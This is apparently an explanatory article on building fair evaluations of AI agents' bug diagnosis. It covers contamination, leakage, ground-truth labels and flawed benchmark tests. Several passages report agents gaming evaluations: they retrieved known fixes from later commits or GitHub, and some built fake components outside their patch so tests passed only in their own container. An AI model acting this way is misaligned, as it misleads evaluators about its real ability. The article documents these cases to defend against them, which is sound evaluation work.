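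AISLE sells an AI system that finds and repairs security flaws. In *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's founder, Fort, reported that all eight models tested detected the bug, including one that cost 11 cents per million tokens. The models received only the faulty function and an explanation that it handles credentials from the network and that the packet itself specifies their length. Each model answered in a single call, without tools.

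Fort calls the results an upper bound on what the same models would manage if they had to search a whole codebase. Another reason for caution is that most of the models Fort retested also reported a flaw in the repaired function.

Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) came out ten days after Anthropic's announcement. Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, ran five models eight times each and concluded that none found the bug reliably. It first gave the models the whole file and asked them to find the vulnerability. Only 2 of the 40 runs put the right function first, both by GPT-5.4. Claude Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven of its eight runs, but always after naming a different bug.

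Semgrep then gave the models the function alone. Its summary doesn't match its detailed results for this test. Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 each named the function and part of the mechanism in all eight runs, and Qwen 3.6-plus did so in six. Gemini 3.1 Pro named the function every time but not the mechanism, which shows little because it was given only one function. Semgrep may have meant that no run earned full marks, which required stating the maximum message size or the exact size of the overflow. Its summary also covers a second, subtler bug in another operating system, OpenBSD, on which the models did worse.

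The two sets of results are therefore compatible. Most models in both companies' tests recognised the problem when they saw only the faulty function, but models almost never put it first when they saw the whole file. The security researcher Sean Heelan had seen a similar effect with another known flaw, which a model found in 8 of 100 runs but in only 1 of 100 when he gave it more code.

AISLE's explanation of what the function does may also have helped. DeepSeek R1 is the only model both companies tested, though perhaps in different versions. It found the bug in all three of Fort's repeat runs, but it named the mechanism in at most three of eight runs for Semgrep, which supplied no such explanation. Three of Semgrep's other runs returned nothing, so part of the difference may have a technical cause.

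Both companies drew conclusions that suit their products. Fort argues that the system around a model matters more than the model. Semgrep recommends using conventional analysis to pick out suspicious code before a language model reads it. The two give much the same advice, and a later experiment lends it some support. In AISLE's *System Over Model*, a simple scanner went through the entire FreeBSD kernel, the core of the operating system, and cheap models detected the bug repeatedly without anyone choosing the code for them. The scanner makes many model calls in parallel, so each call presumably covers a small piece of the code, and the scanner in effect does the narrowing that a person did in earlier tests.

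The result may also depend on luck. When clearbluejar's *System Over Model, Tested* repeated the experiment on about 50 files with two open models, both seemed to miss the bug at first, but a second run cast doubt on that.

Semgrep tested the same models on the same bug with two amounts of help, a design worth copying. Once the container exists, the second version takes little work to prepare, and it can show why an agent failed. Opus 4.6 identified the flaw every time it was given the function alone, but never ranked it first when given the whole file. Its difficulty was picking out the flaw from other suspicious code, which a test at only one level would not have shown.

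## Keeping the model from already knowing or looking up the answer

A model can give the right answer to a known bug without diagnosing it. It may have seen the bug or its fix during training (contamination), or it may find the fix during the run, for example in a later commit or on the web (leakage). An evaluator can prevent leakage by restricting what the agent can reach, and can detect it by reading the logs. Neither measure helps against contamination, so the evaluator has to test the model's memory or choose a bug that the model can't have seen.

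### Testing what a model remembers

OpenAI first noticed contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. One of them came from Django, a Python framework for building websites. The hidden tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task description didn't explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 recalled that Django had added it around version 4.1. An engineer with only the description and the old code would have had little reason to choose that name, so the model's memory of the release notes helped it pass a flawed test.

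In February 2026, OpenAI reported probing the whole benchmark for tasks that models remembered. For each task, GPT-5 received the task's number, description, reference fix and tests. It had 15 turns to get GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 or Gemini 3 Flash to reveal what that model remembered, and could adapt its questions to the earlier answers. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had come out. A second judge checked the most serious cases to make sure that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away.

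All three models reproduced details of some tasks. In another Django example, GPT-5.2 received the task number and a hint that something "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and function and wrote the exact condition that the developers had added, which also covers a missing password, although the hint doesn't mention passwords. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced a different fix, including its line numbers, from only a task number.

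GPT-5.2 put the new check a few lines too early, although OpenAI describes its answer as the exact reference fix. The misplaced check would make the function reject a caller who supplies an email address instead of a username. GPT-5.2 had memorized the content of the fix but not a working patch, though it might well have put the check in the right place if it had been given the code.

The Opus 4.5 example is weaker evidence. The model quoted a programmer's comment and the code below it word for word, but the fix had deleted those lines. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, so Opus could have learned them without seeing the fix.

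If a model reproduces distinctive details of a fix, that is strong evidence that it saw the fix, or a description of it, in training. This doesn't show how much the exposure raised the model's score, because the model might have solved the task anyway. OpenAI says exposure made success more likely, but it published examples but no count of the affected tasks. A model that recalls nothing may still have seen the fix, since it might have recalled details if asked a different question.

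### Telling memory from a good guess

A model can also name the right code without having seen the fix. According to *Cross-Context Verification* (2026), Liang and colleagues found in 2025 that models recalled the right file path up to 76% of the time on SWE-bench, but up to 53% of the time for files outside it. The gap between these figures is more informative than the 76% alone.

Jiang and colleagues ran a closed-book test on DistDebug-Bench, their collection of bugs in distributed systems. They used the 66 bug reports that don't contain the exact name of a faulty file or function. GPT-5.4 had to name the faulty code without access to the repository, tools or the internet. The table shows what share of the faulty files and functions it named on average, in this test and under normal conditions on the same bugs.

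| GPT-5.4 received | Faulty files named | Faulty functions named |
|---|---|---|
| Project name and issue number only | 0% | 0% |
| Report with the issue number | 43.9% | 17.1% |
| Report without the issue number | 42.7% | 21.1% |
| Report and repository | 76.0% | 46.7% |

Including the issue number didn't help GPT-5.4, which suggests that it hadn't associated the numbers with the fixes. The model could still name some of the functions, probably because the reports mention related classes and it knows how these projects are organised. Access to the code more than doubled the share of functions it named.

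The test covered only one model and used fixed prompts, which probe less thoroughly than 15 turns of adaptive questions. A model may also remember a fix only when it sees the surrounding code, which this test withholds. Jiang and colleagues therefore don't rule out memorisation. They also found almost no correlation between a bug's age and how well agents diagnosed it. That is mildly reassuring, but age would also make no difference if the models had memorised old and recent bugs equally well.

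Other checks use the answers from ordinary runs. *Cross-Context Verification* compares answers from separate sessions, on the theory that a memorised solution comes out the same each time while a reasoned one varies. *SWE Atlas* (2026) compares successful patches with the reference fix, since a close match could indicate copying.

Neither check would work on the idle-session bug, because any competent agent would write the same one-line fix every time. A closed-book test would be more useful. From the complaint about forgetting things after lunch, a model could guess that the program drops old messages after a pause. But if it also named the function `next_turn` and the flag `trim`, it would almost certainly have seen the code before.

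### How much memory adds to a score

One way to estimate the effect of prior exposure is to disguise a task and see whether the score falls. In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) first tested recall on SWE-bench Verified by revealing each task description piece by piece, without the code. Every model they tested showed clear signs of exposure on more than 65% of the tasks and could reproduce specific details of the fix or the tests on more than 18%.

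They then disguised the tasks by rewording the report, renaming the project's files, functions and variables, changing the order of definitions within files, and rewriting the code near the bug without changing its behavior. They checked that the old tests still passed and the bug was still there. The table shows the share of tasks that three of the models resolved.

| Model | Original | Reworded report only | New names only | All four changes |
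|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 44.6% | 44.6% | 37.2% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 46.8% | 46.8% | 40.4% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 72.8% | 70.8% | 66.8% | 66.8% |

Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, tested only on the 300 tasks with the strongest signs of exposure, fell from 56.7% to 42.3%. These drops are substantial but far smaller than the share of tasks that showed signs of exposure, so the models could apparently solve most of the exposed tasks without the familiar cues.

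To check whether renaming lowers scores simply by making code harder to read, Chen and colleagues disguised 110 bugs that were newer than GPT-5.4-mini. The model resolved 17.3% of them, about 19 bugs, both with and without the disguise. This supports the memory explanation, but not conclusively, because the same proportional drop as on the older tasks would have been only four or five bugs, and chance could hide a difference of that size.

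An agent can also be familiar with a project without knowing a particular fix. In one Django task, the agent took 37 actions with the original names and 217 with the new ones, but submitted the same patch. Knowing the project's layout had mainly saved it time. This advantage matters when testing how well an agent handles unfamiliar code, even if the agent has never seen the fix.

Another method is to remove the suspect tasks and recalculate the scores. *BenchChecker* (2026) did this for the top ten entries on two leaderboards. Scores fell by up to 11.8% of their original value on SWE-bench Verified and 55.9% on Multi-SWE-bench, which covers more programming languages. On Multi-SWE-bench, the average fall was about 40% for medium-difficulty bugs and 20% for easy ones. Memory may matter more for subtle bugs, where a model is less likely to find the answer by reasoning. But scores would also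 fall if the suspect tasks were easier than the rest.

One model can keep its lead over another after problems they may have memorized are removed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a model that estimates how likely each patch is to come from memory, ignoring similarities that any competent programmer would produce. If the estimate was too high for any model, Anthropic removed the problem from every model's score. At the standard threshold, which removed 8–15% of the problems, Mythos Preview's lead over Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 percentage points. An evaluation with only one bug can't use this method, because removing that bug would leave nothing to test.

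### Finding the fix during the run

A benchmark with relatively little contamination can still leak answers. OpenAI's probe found fewer and milder cases of recall on SWE-bench Pro than on SWE-bench Verified, and the company recommended Pro as a replacement. But The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, which ranks AI models, dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models had copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. OpenAI later withdrew its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, citing flawed tasks.

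Jiang and colleagues read the logs of their early experiments and found that agents had searched the repository for later commits and retrieved the fix. The names of the working folders also contained the original issue number, which gave the agents something to search for. They deleted all commits after the snapshot and renamed the folders. They also built a guard that scans each run's visible reasoning, commands and command output for the issue number. They discard and repeat any run that contains it.

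The guard flagged 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 runs before the clean-up and 4 afterwards. It doesn't measure copying directly. Of the 1,023 matches in the first set of runs, 1,007 were in command output and 16 in the agent's own commands, so the number may often have appeared on screen without the agent looking for it. The guard would also miss an agent that found the fix without displaying the number.

Leakage can bias a comparison between models. With the later commits still present, the guard flagged 28% of GPT-5.4's runs and 2% of GPT-5.3-Codex's, so GPT-5.4 would have had many more opportunities to see the answer under the same conditions.

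Cursor, which makes a coding tool and its own models, found a similar problem. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain describes an AI auditor that read 731 runs of Claude Opus 4.8 on SWE-bench Pro and concluded that 63% of the successful runs had retrieved the known fix. When Cursor removed the repository's history and restricted internet access, the score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. The score would have fallen much further if Opus had needed the known fix every time it retrieved one, so it could apparently solve most of those bugs without looking up the fix.

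*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern. A leading model had copied the reference fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and it still solved 237 of those 351 after the researchers blocked GitHub.

Restricting access cut Opus 4.8's lead over Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Multilingual by more than half, from about 15 points to 6. Some of that drop may not have been due to cheating, because the restrictions also block legitimate uses of the web, such as reading documentation. Jain adds that the size of the gap depends on the prompt. Models tried to find the fix more often when the instructions told them to keep working without stopping.

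Dan and colleagues prevent this kind of leakage by letting the agent's container connect only to the model while the agent works. They also turn off any web search that the harness would run outside the container, and remove the fix from the repository's history. They then apply the agent's patch to a fresh copy of the container and run the tests there. The fresh copy proved necessary because some agents, when they couldn't download a component, made a fake version outside their patch. Their patches then passed the tests in their own container but failed in the fresh one.

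An offline container takes more work to prepare because it must already hold everything the program needs. It is also less realistic, since engineers normally search the web and read a project's history. For a known bug, a reasonable compromise is to keep the commits from before the snapshot and delete the later ones. The agent can then use the earlier history to learn when and why a suspicious line appeared, which is legitimate evidence for a diagnosis.

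### Why public bugs lose their value

A write-up of a bug usually explains the cause in plain language, and other people may repeat the explanation in articles and forum posts. Any model trained afterwards may learn the cause. This especially distorts comparisons between successive versions of a model, because the newest version has usually been trained on the most recent data. It may be the only version trained on the write-up, and its higher score would then look like better debugging.

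The cause of Anthropic's bug with the cleared reasoning is now public, but it wasn't when the company compared Opus 4.7 with Opus 4.6. If a model was trained on data from after April 2026, that data may include the explanation. An agent with web access could find it in seconds, whatever its training cutoff.

### Comparing the defences

Most defences protect against either contamination or leakage, and several only delay the problem.

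| Defence | What it prevents | Cost or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| Bug newer than the training cutoff | Recall of the fix | Expires as newer models arrive |
| Private code | Recall and lookup of both the code and the fix | Outsiders can't check the task |
| Unpublished task on public code | Recall and lookup of the fix | Someone must write the fix, and the model may know the code |
| Held-out tasks | Future training on those tasks | Outsiders can inspect only the published ones |
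| Canary string | Future training, if developers filter for it | Depends on their cooperation |
| Rewritten report | Recognition of the original wording | Had almost no effect on scores |
| Offline container without later commits | Lookup during the run | Doesn't affect what the model remembers |

**Newer bugs and private code.** *Harness or Model?* (Arjmandi, 2026) combined these two defences by drawing 179 of its 256 tasks from four private codebases and the other 77 from programming-contest problems published after the models' training cutoffs. The latest cutoff was 31 January 2026, and Arjmandi added a 30-day buffer, which excluded contest problems published before 2 March.

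This approach depends on knowing the models' cutoffs and on testing the intended model. Asking a model for its cutoff isn't reliable. DeepSeek's model gave three different dates, from July 2023 to July 2024. Arjmandi therefore relied on documented cutoffs and checked the model's identity before each phase of the study. A model with a similar name to one in the study had a March 2026 cutoff, so using it by mistake would have undermined the protection.

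Private code remains usable for testing new models as long as it stays private. Arjmandi released the software for running and grading the tasks, but not the tasks themselves. A team that tests a commercial model sends its code to the provider, so the team should check that the provider won't train on that code.

**Unpublished and held-out tasks.** Besides keeping the solutions to ExpertCrowd-SWE unpublished, Vrdoljak and colleagues compared the tasks with about 500,000 records from 93 public datasets and found no duplicates. They also monitor the projects the tasks build on for overlapping changes. They released 24 tasks so that others could inspect the method, and kept 76 private because the published ones will eventually enter training data.

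This is probably the best option for a team without a suitable private bug, but it takes skilled labour. The models also still have the advantage of being familiar with the surrounding public code, since they have probably trained on it.

A canary string is unique text that marks a document as test material. Developers can use it to find the document and exclude it from training, and a model that can reproduce the string has probably seen marked material. OpenAI recommends filtering strictly for these strings and password-protecting published test sets. A canary doesn't protect the test if a developer doesn't filter for it or if somebody copies the explanation without the string. Arjmandi put canaries in the private tasks but did not test whether the models could reproduce them.

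**Rewritten reports.** For the refactoring tasks in *SWE Atlas*, experts wrote new instructions, but the reference changes come from public projects. Chen and colleagues' results suggest that rewording alone does little to stop a model from remembering the answer, since the code still contains familiar cues. Rewriting a report is still worth doing to remove hints such as the issue number. Changing names in the code has a bigger effect, but it requires careful checks, and it more than tripled the amount of text that DeepSeek-v4-Flash processed.

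For a team with one bug, a private incident in an offline container offers the most protection. The team should also keep the cause unpublished for as long as it wants to use the bug to compare models.

### Probing a bug before use

1. List every public trace of the bug, including the report, the fix, the release notes and any write-up. Compare their dates with the documented training cutoff of each model.
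2. Give each model the bug report without the code, in several separate sessions with web search turned off, and ask for the cause and the fix. Repeat this with only the project's name and the issue number, and try different wordings.
3. Ask someone who knows the fix to mark every correct detail that the model couldn't have inferred from the prompt. Exact names and quoted comments are stronger evidence of memory than a plausible general explanation.
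4. Run the same test on a similar bug that the models can't have seen. The result shows how much they can achieve by guessing.
5. Search the agent's container for later commits, the issue number, the hidden tests and any installed copy of the repaired program. Confirm that the agent can't reach the web.
6. Run the agent a few times and read the logs for attempts to find the fix. If one succeeds, discard that run, block the route and try again.
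7. If a model recalls specific details of the fix, choose another bug. Otherwise, record the date and the result, and repeat the memory test for every new model.

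## Writing down the correct diagnosis

To score a diagnosis, the evaluator needs a written account of what went wrong. The reference fix is the natural starting point, but what the developers changed isn't always what was broken.

When developers fix a bug, they often add tests, tidy the surrounding code or insert extra checks in the same change, and these edits don't show where the fault is. Some fixes only guard against the symptom, in different code from the fault. If one function produces a bad value and another crashes on it, a developer may make the second function ignore bad values. A fix can also be incomplete, as the security researcher Sean Heelan discovered about one he had proposed. An evaluator who treats an incomplete fix as the correct diagnosis may penalise an agent for understanding the bug better than the developers did.

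Even a complete and tidy fix doesn't explain the bug, and agents seem to need that explanation. In *From Finding to Fixing*, Shi, Yang and Chen (2026) gave GPT-5.6 Luna the location of the reference fix, a description of the cause, or both, and found that knowing the cause could improve repairs beyond what the location alone achieved. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* reports a similar benefit. Five repair agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 resolved 48.5% of the bugs unaided and 70.9% with a diagnosis from FORECAST, which lists in order the conditions and values that distinguish the failing runs. The agents lost most of that gain when the researchers shuffled the steps or reduced each one to its location.

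### A form for the ground truth

A useful ground truth has four parts:

| Part | What it records | Entry for the idle-session bug |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The conditions that bring on the failure | A user returns after more than an hour and then sends at least one more message |
| Causal chain | Each step from the trigger to the symptom | The pause sets `session.trim`. The code trims the history but leaves the flag set, so it trims again on every later turn. The model receives only the newest message |
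| Faulty code | The smallest part of the snapshot that contains the fault | The `if session.trim:` block in `next_turn`, which lacks a reset |
| Refuting observation | A result that would show the account to be wrong | The forgetting continues after someone adds the reset, or it also happens in sessions without a long pause |

A diagnosis is probably too vague to grade answers against if nobody can think of a result that would refute it. The evaluator should fill in the form before running any model, since an agent's plausible answer could influence what the evaluator counts as correct.

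In the idle-session bug the fault is a missing line, so the snapshot has no wrong line to mark. *Agentic Code Reasoning* (2026) handles such cases by defining a region for each separate edit in the fix. The region is the deleted lines, or the insertion point if the edit only adds lines. An answer matches if its line range overlaps the region. This would be too strict for the idle-session bug, because an agent that pointed to the line where the code sets the flag would miss the insertion point by a couple of lines. It is fairer to mark the whole block and allow a few lines either side.

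### ZooKeeper-2845

The correct diagnosis of ZooKeeper-2845, the bug in which a server kept an old copy of its database, is harder to write down because the report and the cause point to different code. Like Anthropic's bug, it came with a change meant to make resuming faster. Apache ZooKeeper's *ZOOKEEPER 2678* describes an installation with 3.4 GB of data that could take more than five minutes to form a new quorum, a majority of servers that work together under one leader. Each server was clearing its database and reading it back from disk before the election started. The developers changed this so that servers kept the database in memory.

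The later bug report from Apache ZooKeeper gives a scenario with three servers. C is the leader, A and B are followers, and all three have data up to transaction T0. Put together with the label from Jiang and colleagues, the causal chain is:

1. C receives a request to create a piece of data. It writes the request to its log on disk as transaction T1, but has not yet applied T1 to its database in memory.
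2. A and B restart before T1 reaches them. They form a new quorum with B as leader.
3. C no longer has enough followers, so it stops serving and looks for a leader. Its shutdown function keeps the database in memory, which ends at T0.
4. C reports T0 as its latest transaction. B also ends at T0, so it sends C no corrections, and T1 stays in C's log.
5. C restarts before it has saved a new snapshot of its data. It replays the log, including T1, and now has data that A and B lack.

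The unlucky timing of the restarts triggers the bug, and the faulty code is the part of the shutdown function that keeps the database. An engineer could test this diagnosis by making C clear its database in step 3 and reload it from disk. C should then find T1 in its log and report it, which allows B to have it removed. If the servers still ended up with different data, the diagnosis would be wrong. The experiment is practical because the person who reported the bug supplied a test that reproduces it consistently.

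A developer could also add a safeguard where C synchronises with B. Jiang and colleagues accept that this might reduce the inconsistency, but C's memory would still not match its log. The reporter instead planned to reconcile the saved data with the log before the election. Later code brings the database up to date at the end of the shutdown function. Apache ZooKeeper's *ZOOKEEPER 3598* explains that this step can make the data inconsistent if another thread is still writing. Developers can therefore intervene in several places, but they have to deal with the same mismatch in each.

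An agent that names the speed-up as the change that introduced the bug must also say what it broke, because Apache ZooKeeper links the same change to a second data inconsistency and to an unreliable test.

Even when the mechanism is clear, people can disagree about which lines are at fault. Jiang and colleagues print two versions of the ZooKeeper-2845 label. One marks four lines of `ZooKeeperServer.shutdown`. The other marks 35 lines of that function and six lines of `QuorumPeer.getLastLoggedZxid`, which, judging by its name, looks up the last transaction in the log. `QuorumPeer` is in the folder with the election code, so an agent that never left that folder could earn partial credit under the longer label but none under the shorter one.

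The paper also gives inconsistent totals of 218 and 219 faulty blocks, 54 and 55 bugs with several blocks, and 28 and 29 bugs that span several files. Adding a second block, in another file, to one bug's label would explain all three differences. That bug may well be ZooKeeper-2845.

### How well annotators agree

Three annotators labelled each bug in DistDebug-Bench using the report, the fix and the surrounding code. They marked the smallest part of the old code that contained the fault, and left out tests, refactoring, cleanup and extra safety checks unless the explanation depended on them.

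For 51 of the 120 bugs, the researchers had kept the three independent sets of labels from before the annotators reconciled them, so they could measure agreement. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which allows for the fact that people sometimes agree by chance:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the annotators agreed no more often than they would by chance. If two annotators disagreed on 2% of their decisions, and random labels would disagree on 25%, alpha would be 1 − 0.02/0.25 = 0.92. Jiang and colleagues report 0.919 for the choice of files and 0.866 for the choice of functions. Researchers usually treat values above 0.8 as reliable.

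The annotators agreed less on exact lines, partly because they divided the same faulty region into different blocks. When the researchers allowed five lines of leeway, the annotators' blocks covered about 86% of one another's.

The figures show that people can apply the labelling rules consistently, but they are weaker evidence that the labels are right, because all three annotators had seen the same fix. About three quarters of the final labels lie in a single file, and annotators would probably agree on that file even if the fix were misleading. A team with one bug can get more independent evidence from the engineer who tries the task without seeing the fix. If that engineer's explanation matches the account written from the fix, the team has good reason to trust that account.

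Jiang and colleagues also tried to automate the labelling on 12 bugs, in which people had marked 22 faulty blocks. A language model that picked the faulty code out of each fix marked 15 blocks, including 12 of those 22. A program that extracted changed code by fixed rules found 17 of the 22, but it marked 52 blocks in total, most of them irrelevant. A model can save time by drafting a label, but it missed 10 of the 22 blocks in this small sample, so a person still has to look for what it left out.

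### Labels from patches and from reading

Larger benchmarks often use labels that need less human judgement. *FaultLoc* takes its labels from developers' patches for 900 real vulnerabilities. The agent receives a bug report and an input that triggers the flaw, and must identify the code responsible. Even leading agents' answers overlapped only about 40% with the faulty lines.

The benchmark is meant to expose agents that only suppress a crash where it happens, but developers sometimes do this too. When they do, the benchmark treats the crash site as the correct location, and an agent that traces the flaw to its origin is scored as wrong. This may explain some of the low overlap, although agents also often chose the wrong file entirely.

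*SWE-Explore* takes its labels from the code that successful agents read. It covers 848 issues from 203 projects, and for each one an agent must return a ranked list of relevant passages within a line limit. According to The Decoder's *AI coding agents find the right file but miss the exact lines*, the researchers took at least two successful runs by strong models for each issue and extracted the files and lines that each run examined before its fix. They gave weight to passages that several runs had read, added a few important passages in a separate check, and reviewed every passage by hand. General coding agents covered only 14% to 19% of the labeled lines.

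Those lines matter for repair. On the easier tasks, a repair model mostly failed when it saw less than half of the marked regions, and its success rate jumped as that share rose from 50% to 75%. However, code can be worth reading without being faulty. In the idle-session bug, a careful agent would probably read `ask_model` to see what it does with the history, and would find nothing wrong. The method also requires two successful runs, so it can't label a bug that no model has solved. A run that passed the tests with a surface fix would count as successful, even if the agent had never read the faulty code.

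The code needed to resolve a bug can be much longer than the faulty code itself. For *CONTEXTBENCH* (2026), developers traced outward from each reference fix to find the needed code and marked about 460 lines per task on average. The median faulty block in DistDebug-Bench has four lines.

The researchers then gave GPT-5 only the marked code and let it try to write a fix, typically five times. If at least one attempt passed the tests, they accepted the marked code as sufficient, and a second annotator removed anything unnecessary from it. An evaluator can test a written diagnosis in a similar way by giving it to an engineer who doesn't know the bug. If the engineer can't work out what to change, the causal chain probably has a gap.

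### Changing only the supposed cause

A pattern that appears only in failing runs may be a consequence of the fault. In the idle-session bug, the history is too short whenever the assistant forgets, but the flag causes the short history. *Improving Repair Agents with Cause-Chain Diagnoses* acknowledges this limit of FORECAST, which compares failing and passing runs. To show that removing a supposed cause would prevent the failure, someone has to change the program's state and check whether it still fails.

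For a known bug, the evaluator can do this before testing any model:

1. Reproduce the failure on the snapshot. If it is intermittent, repeat the trigger until the failure rate is clear.
2. Write down what the diagnosis predicts along the way. For ZooKeeper-2845, C should report T0 in step 4 although its log contains T1.
3. Change only the supposed cause, without the rest of the reference fix, and repeat the trigger. The failure should disappear, and the intermediate values should change as predicted.
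4. Vary the trigger. A longer pause or a different order of events should not bring the failure back.
5. Apply the whole reference fix, then undo only the part that addresses the supposed cause. The failure should return.

Varying the trigger helps expose superficial fixes, such as raising `IDLE_LIMIT` to 24 hours. Checking the intermediate values also helps, because a guard against the symptom can stop the failure while the earlier steps still go wrong.

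If either of two faults is enough to cause a failure, removing only one won't stop it, even though the diagnosis may be partly right. The evaluator then has to remove both and restore them one at a time. If the failure occurs only when both faults are present, removing either will stop it, and the ground truth should list both.

### When to accept another answer

Two diagnoses can name different causes, or name the same cause and propose different fixes. In the idle-session bug, one agent might recommend resetting the flag, and another might recommend replacing it with a local variable that lasts for only one turn. Both have correctly identified the cause, which is that the flag persists after it is needed. An agent that blames the language model's limited memory has named a different cause and is wrong.

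Shi and colleagues found that successful agents make some of their changes in places that a single reference patch doesn't include. To see how often this makes a correct diagnosis look wrong, Jiang and colleagues examined 20 answers from GPT-5.4 that had reached none of the labelled code. Four explained the failure correctly but attributed it to a different place, and the other 16 were wrong or incomplete. One of the four attributed a crash to a particular check function, while the label marked the broader code that processes requests.

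The researchers then had Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra review 178 labelled blocks that agents had missed. A reviewer could accept an answer that named the labelled code but gave the wrong line numbers. It could also accept a different location if a change there alone would prevent the failure, unless the location was just a caller, the place where the symptom appeared or a defensive check.

After weighting the sample to represent the whole benchmark, the researchers estimated that both reviewers would accept 4.5% of the misses. As the only reviewer, Opus 5.5 would accept 5.6%, and GPT-6 Astra would accept 16.3%. The reviewers gave the same verdict on 87% of the blocks, but they rejected most blocks, so they would often have agreed by chance. The rule seems sound, but they clearly applied it differently. In an evaluation with only one bug, a person should decide the disputed cases.

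The following rules cover most of them:

- Accept a different location if the agent gives the same causal chain and a change there removes the fault itself.
- If the agent gives the right causal chain but recommends only a guard against the symptom, accept the explanation and reject the location.
- If the agent names a different cause, test it in the same way as the original one. If it passes, correct the ground truth and rescore every earlier run, including those of other models.
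- If the failure needs several faults, decide in advance which of them an answer must name.

An agent may also find the right cause through evidence the evaluator did not expect. *DataTrace* (2026), a benchmark of faults in database systems, derives each root cause and its supporting evidence mechanically from the structure of the task. Its grader accepts only one path through the evidence, so an agent that found the cause another way could lose credit. An evaluator testing a single bug can avoid this by checking whether the agent's evidence supports its conclusion, whichever files that evidence came from.

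Some bugs are too ambiguous to use. *Assessing the Impact of Code Changes on the Fault Localizability* excludes programs with incomplete specifications because nobody can be certain where the fault lies. The same problem arises when two components use conflicting data formats and no document specifies which is correct. The idle-session bug has no written specification either, but its report says that the assistant should remember what the user said a minute ago, which is enough to establish the correct behavior. The evaluator should drop a bug if informed engineers still disagree about the mechanism after discussing it, or if no experiment can distinguish their explanations. A bug is also unsuitable if the evaluator has to accept so many answers that a vague one would pass.

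## Writing tests that accept every correct fix

An agent can fix a bug correctly and still fail because the tests require something that the bug report didn't mention. Such false rejections make a model look worse than it is. They can also distort comparisons between models, because a model that remembers the original fix may know what the tests require.

SWE-sweep (Lieret et al.) counts tests as fair only if any reasonable fix for the bug would pass them. The usual check, that the tests fail on the snapshot and pass with the reference fix, doesn't show whether other reasonable fixes would pass.

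### Why a project's own tests are too strict

Benchmarks usually take their tests from the pull request that fixed the bug. The developer wrote those tests to confirm that one change worked and had no reason to allow for other correct fixes. *SWE-ABS* (2026) points out that distinguishing all correct solutions from all incorrect ones is a different task.

The task pylint-4551 in SWE-bench Verified shows what can go wrong. Pylint checks Python code and comes with pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a codebase. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, which are notes in the code about what kind of value a variable holds. For a class with the parameter `a: str = None`, the user wanted the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

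The developers' fix added a helper function called `get_annotation`, and their tests import it by name, but the task description doesn't mention that name. An agent can make pyreverse read type hints without creating a function by that name. Python then can't load the test file, so none of its tests run to check whether the diagram is right.

The import is unfair only when used to grade other people's fixes. It is reasonable within the project, and Pylint's developers have kept it in their test suite, where it would alert anyone who removed the function by mistake.

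In sympy-18199, the tests cover bugs that the description leaves out. SymPy is a Python library for symbolic mathematics, and its function `nthroot_mod(a, n, p)` looks for numbers x such that xⁿ and a leave the same remainder when divided by p. If p divides a, then x = 0 is a solution, but the function omitted it. The pull request fixed this and two other reported problems and, according to its summary, added support for composite moduli (values of p that aren't prime). The task description mentions only the missing zero. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed that problem correctly but failed the tests for the other two.

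*PAIChecker* (Wang, Xu and He, 2026) reports 12 tasks in SWE-bench Verified where the pull request resolves several issues but the description covers only one. It also describes a task from Astropy, an astronomy library, in which a user asked for an error message that names the missing columns. The test requires one exact sentence, so it rejects a message that gives the same information in other words.

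### OpenAI's two audits

OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024, partly to remove tests so specific that they rejected correct fixes. Three engineers reviewed each task. In February 2026, OpenAI reported a second review of 138 of the 500 tasks. Its o3 model had not solved these 138 consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and another team checked every problem they flagged.

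They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of these tasks. In 35.5%, the tests enforced details of the implementation, as in pylint-4551. In 18.8%, they checked behaviour that wasn't in the description, as in sympy-18199. The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

These percentages don't apply to the whole benchmark. OpenAI chose the tasks because a strong model kept failing them, and unfair tests are one reason a model fails. Wu and colleagues note that an estimate for all 500 tasks would require a representative sample. Still, 59.4% of the 138 audited tasks is 82, so at least 16% of the benchmark was flawed even after the original screening.

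OpenAI then recommended SWE-Bench Pro, and audited that too. As OpenAI reported in July 2026, an automated filter first examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks, and flagged 286. Two separate reviews of the flagged tasks followed:

- Agents built on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task several times. They could run the tests and read the repository, which helped them judge whether an engineer could infer a missing detail from nearby code. A researcher made the final decision and classed 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark.
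- Five engineers reviewed each task and formed their own opinions before they saw the filter's analysis. They classed 249 tasks as broken, or 34.1%.

OpenAI summarised this as about 30% and withdrew its recommendation. Unlike the February figures, these percentages refer to the whole public benchmark. They may be too low, because neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had passed.

Most of the flaws fell into four categories:

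| Flaw | Effect |
|---|---|
| Overly strict tests | Correct fixes fail because they differ from the original in a detail that the description leaves open |
| Underspecified description | Correct fixes fail because the tests check requirements that nobody stated or could reasonably infer |
| Misleading description | An agent that follows the instructions does the wrong thing or fails the tests |
| Low-coverage tests | Incomplete fixes pass |

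Even a very small error can make a task description misleading. The Decoder mentions an OpenLibrary task whose description specifies one space where the hidden test requires two.

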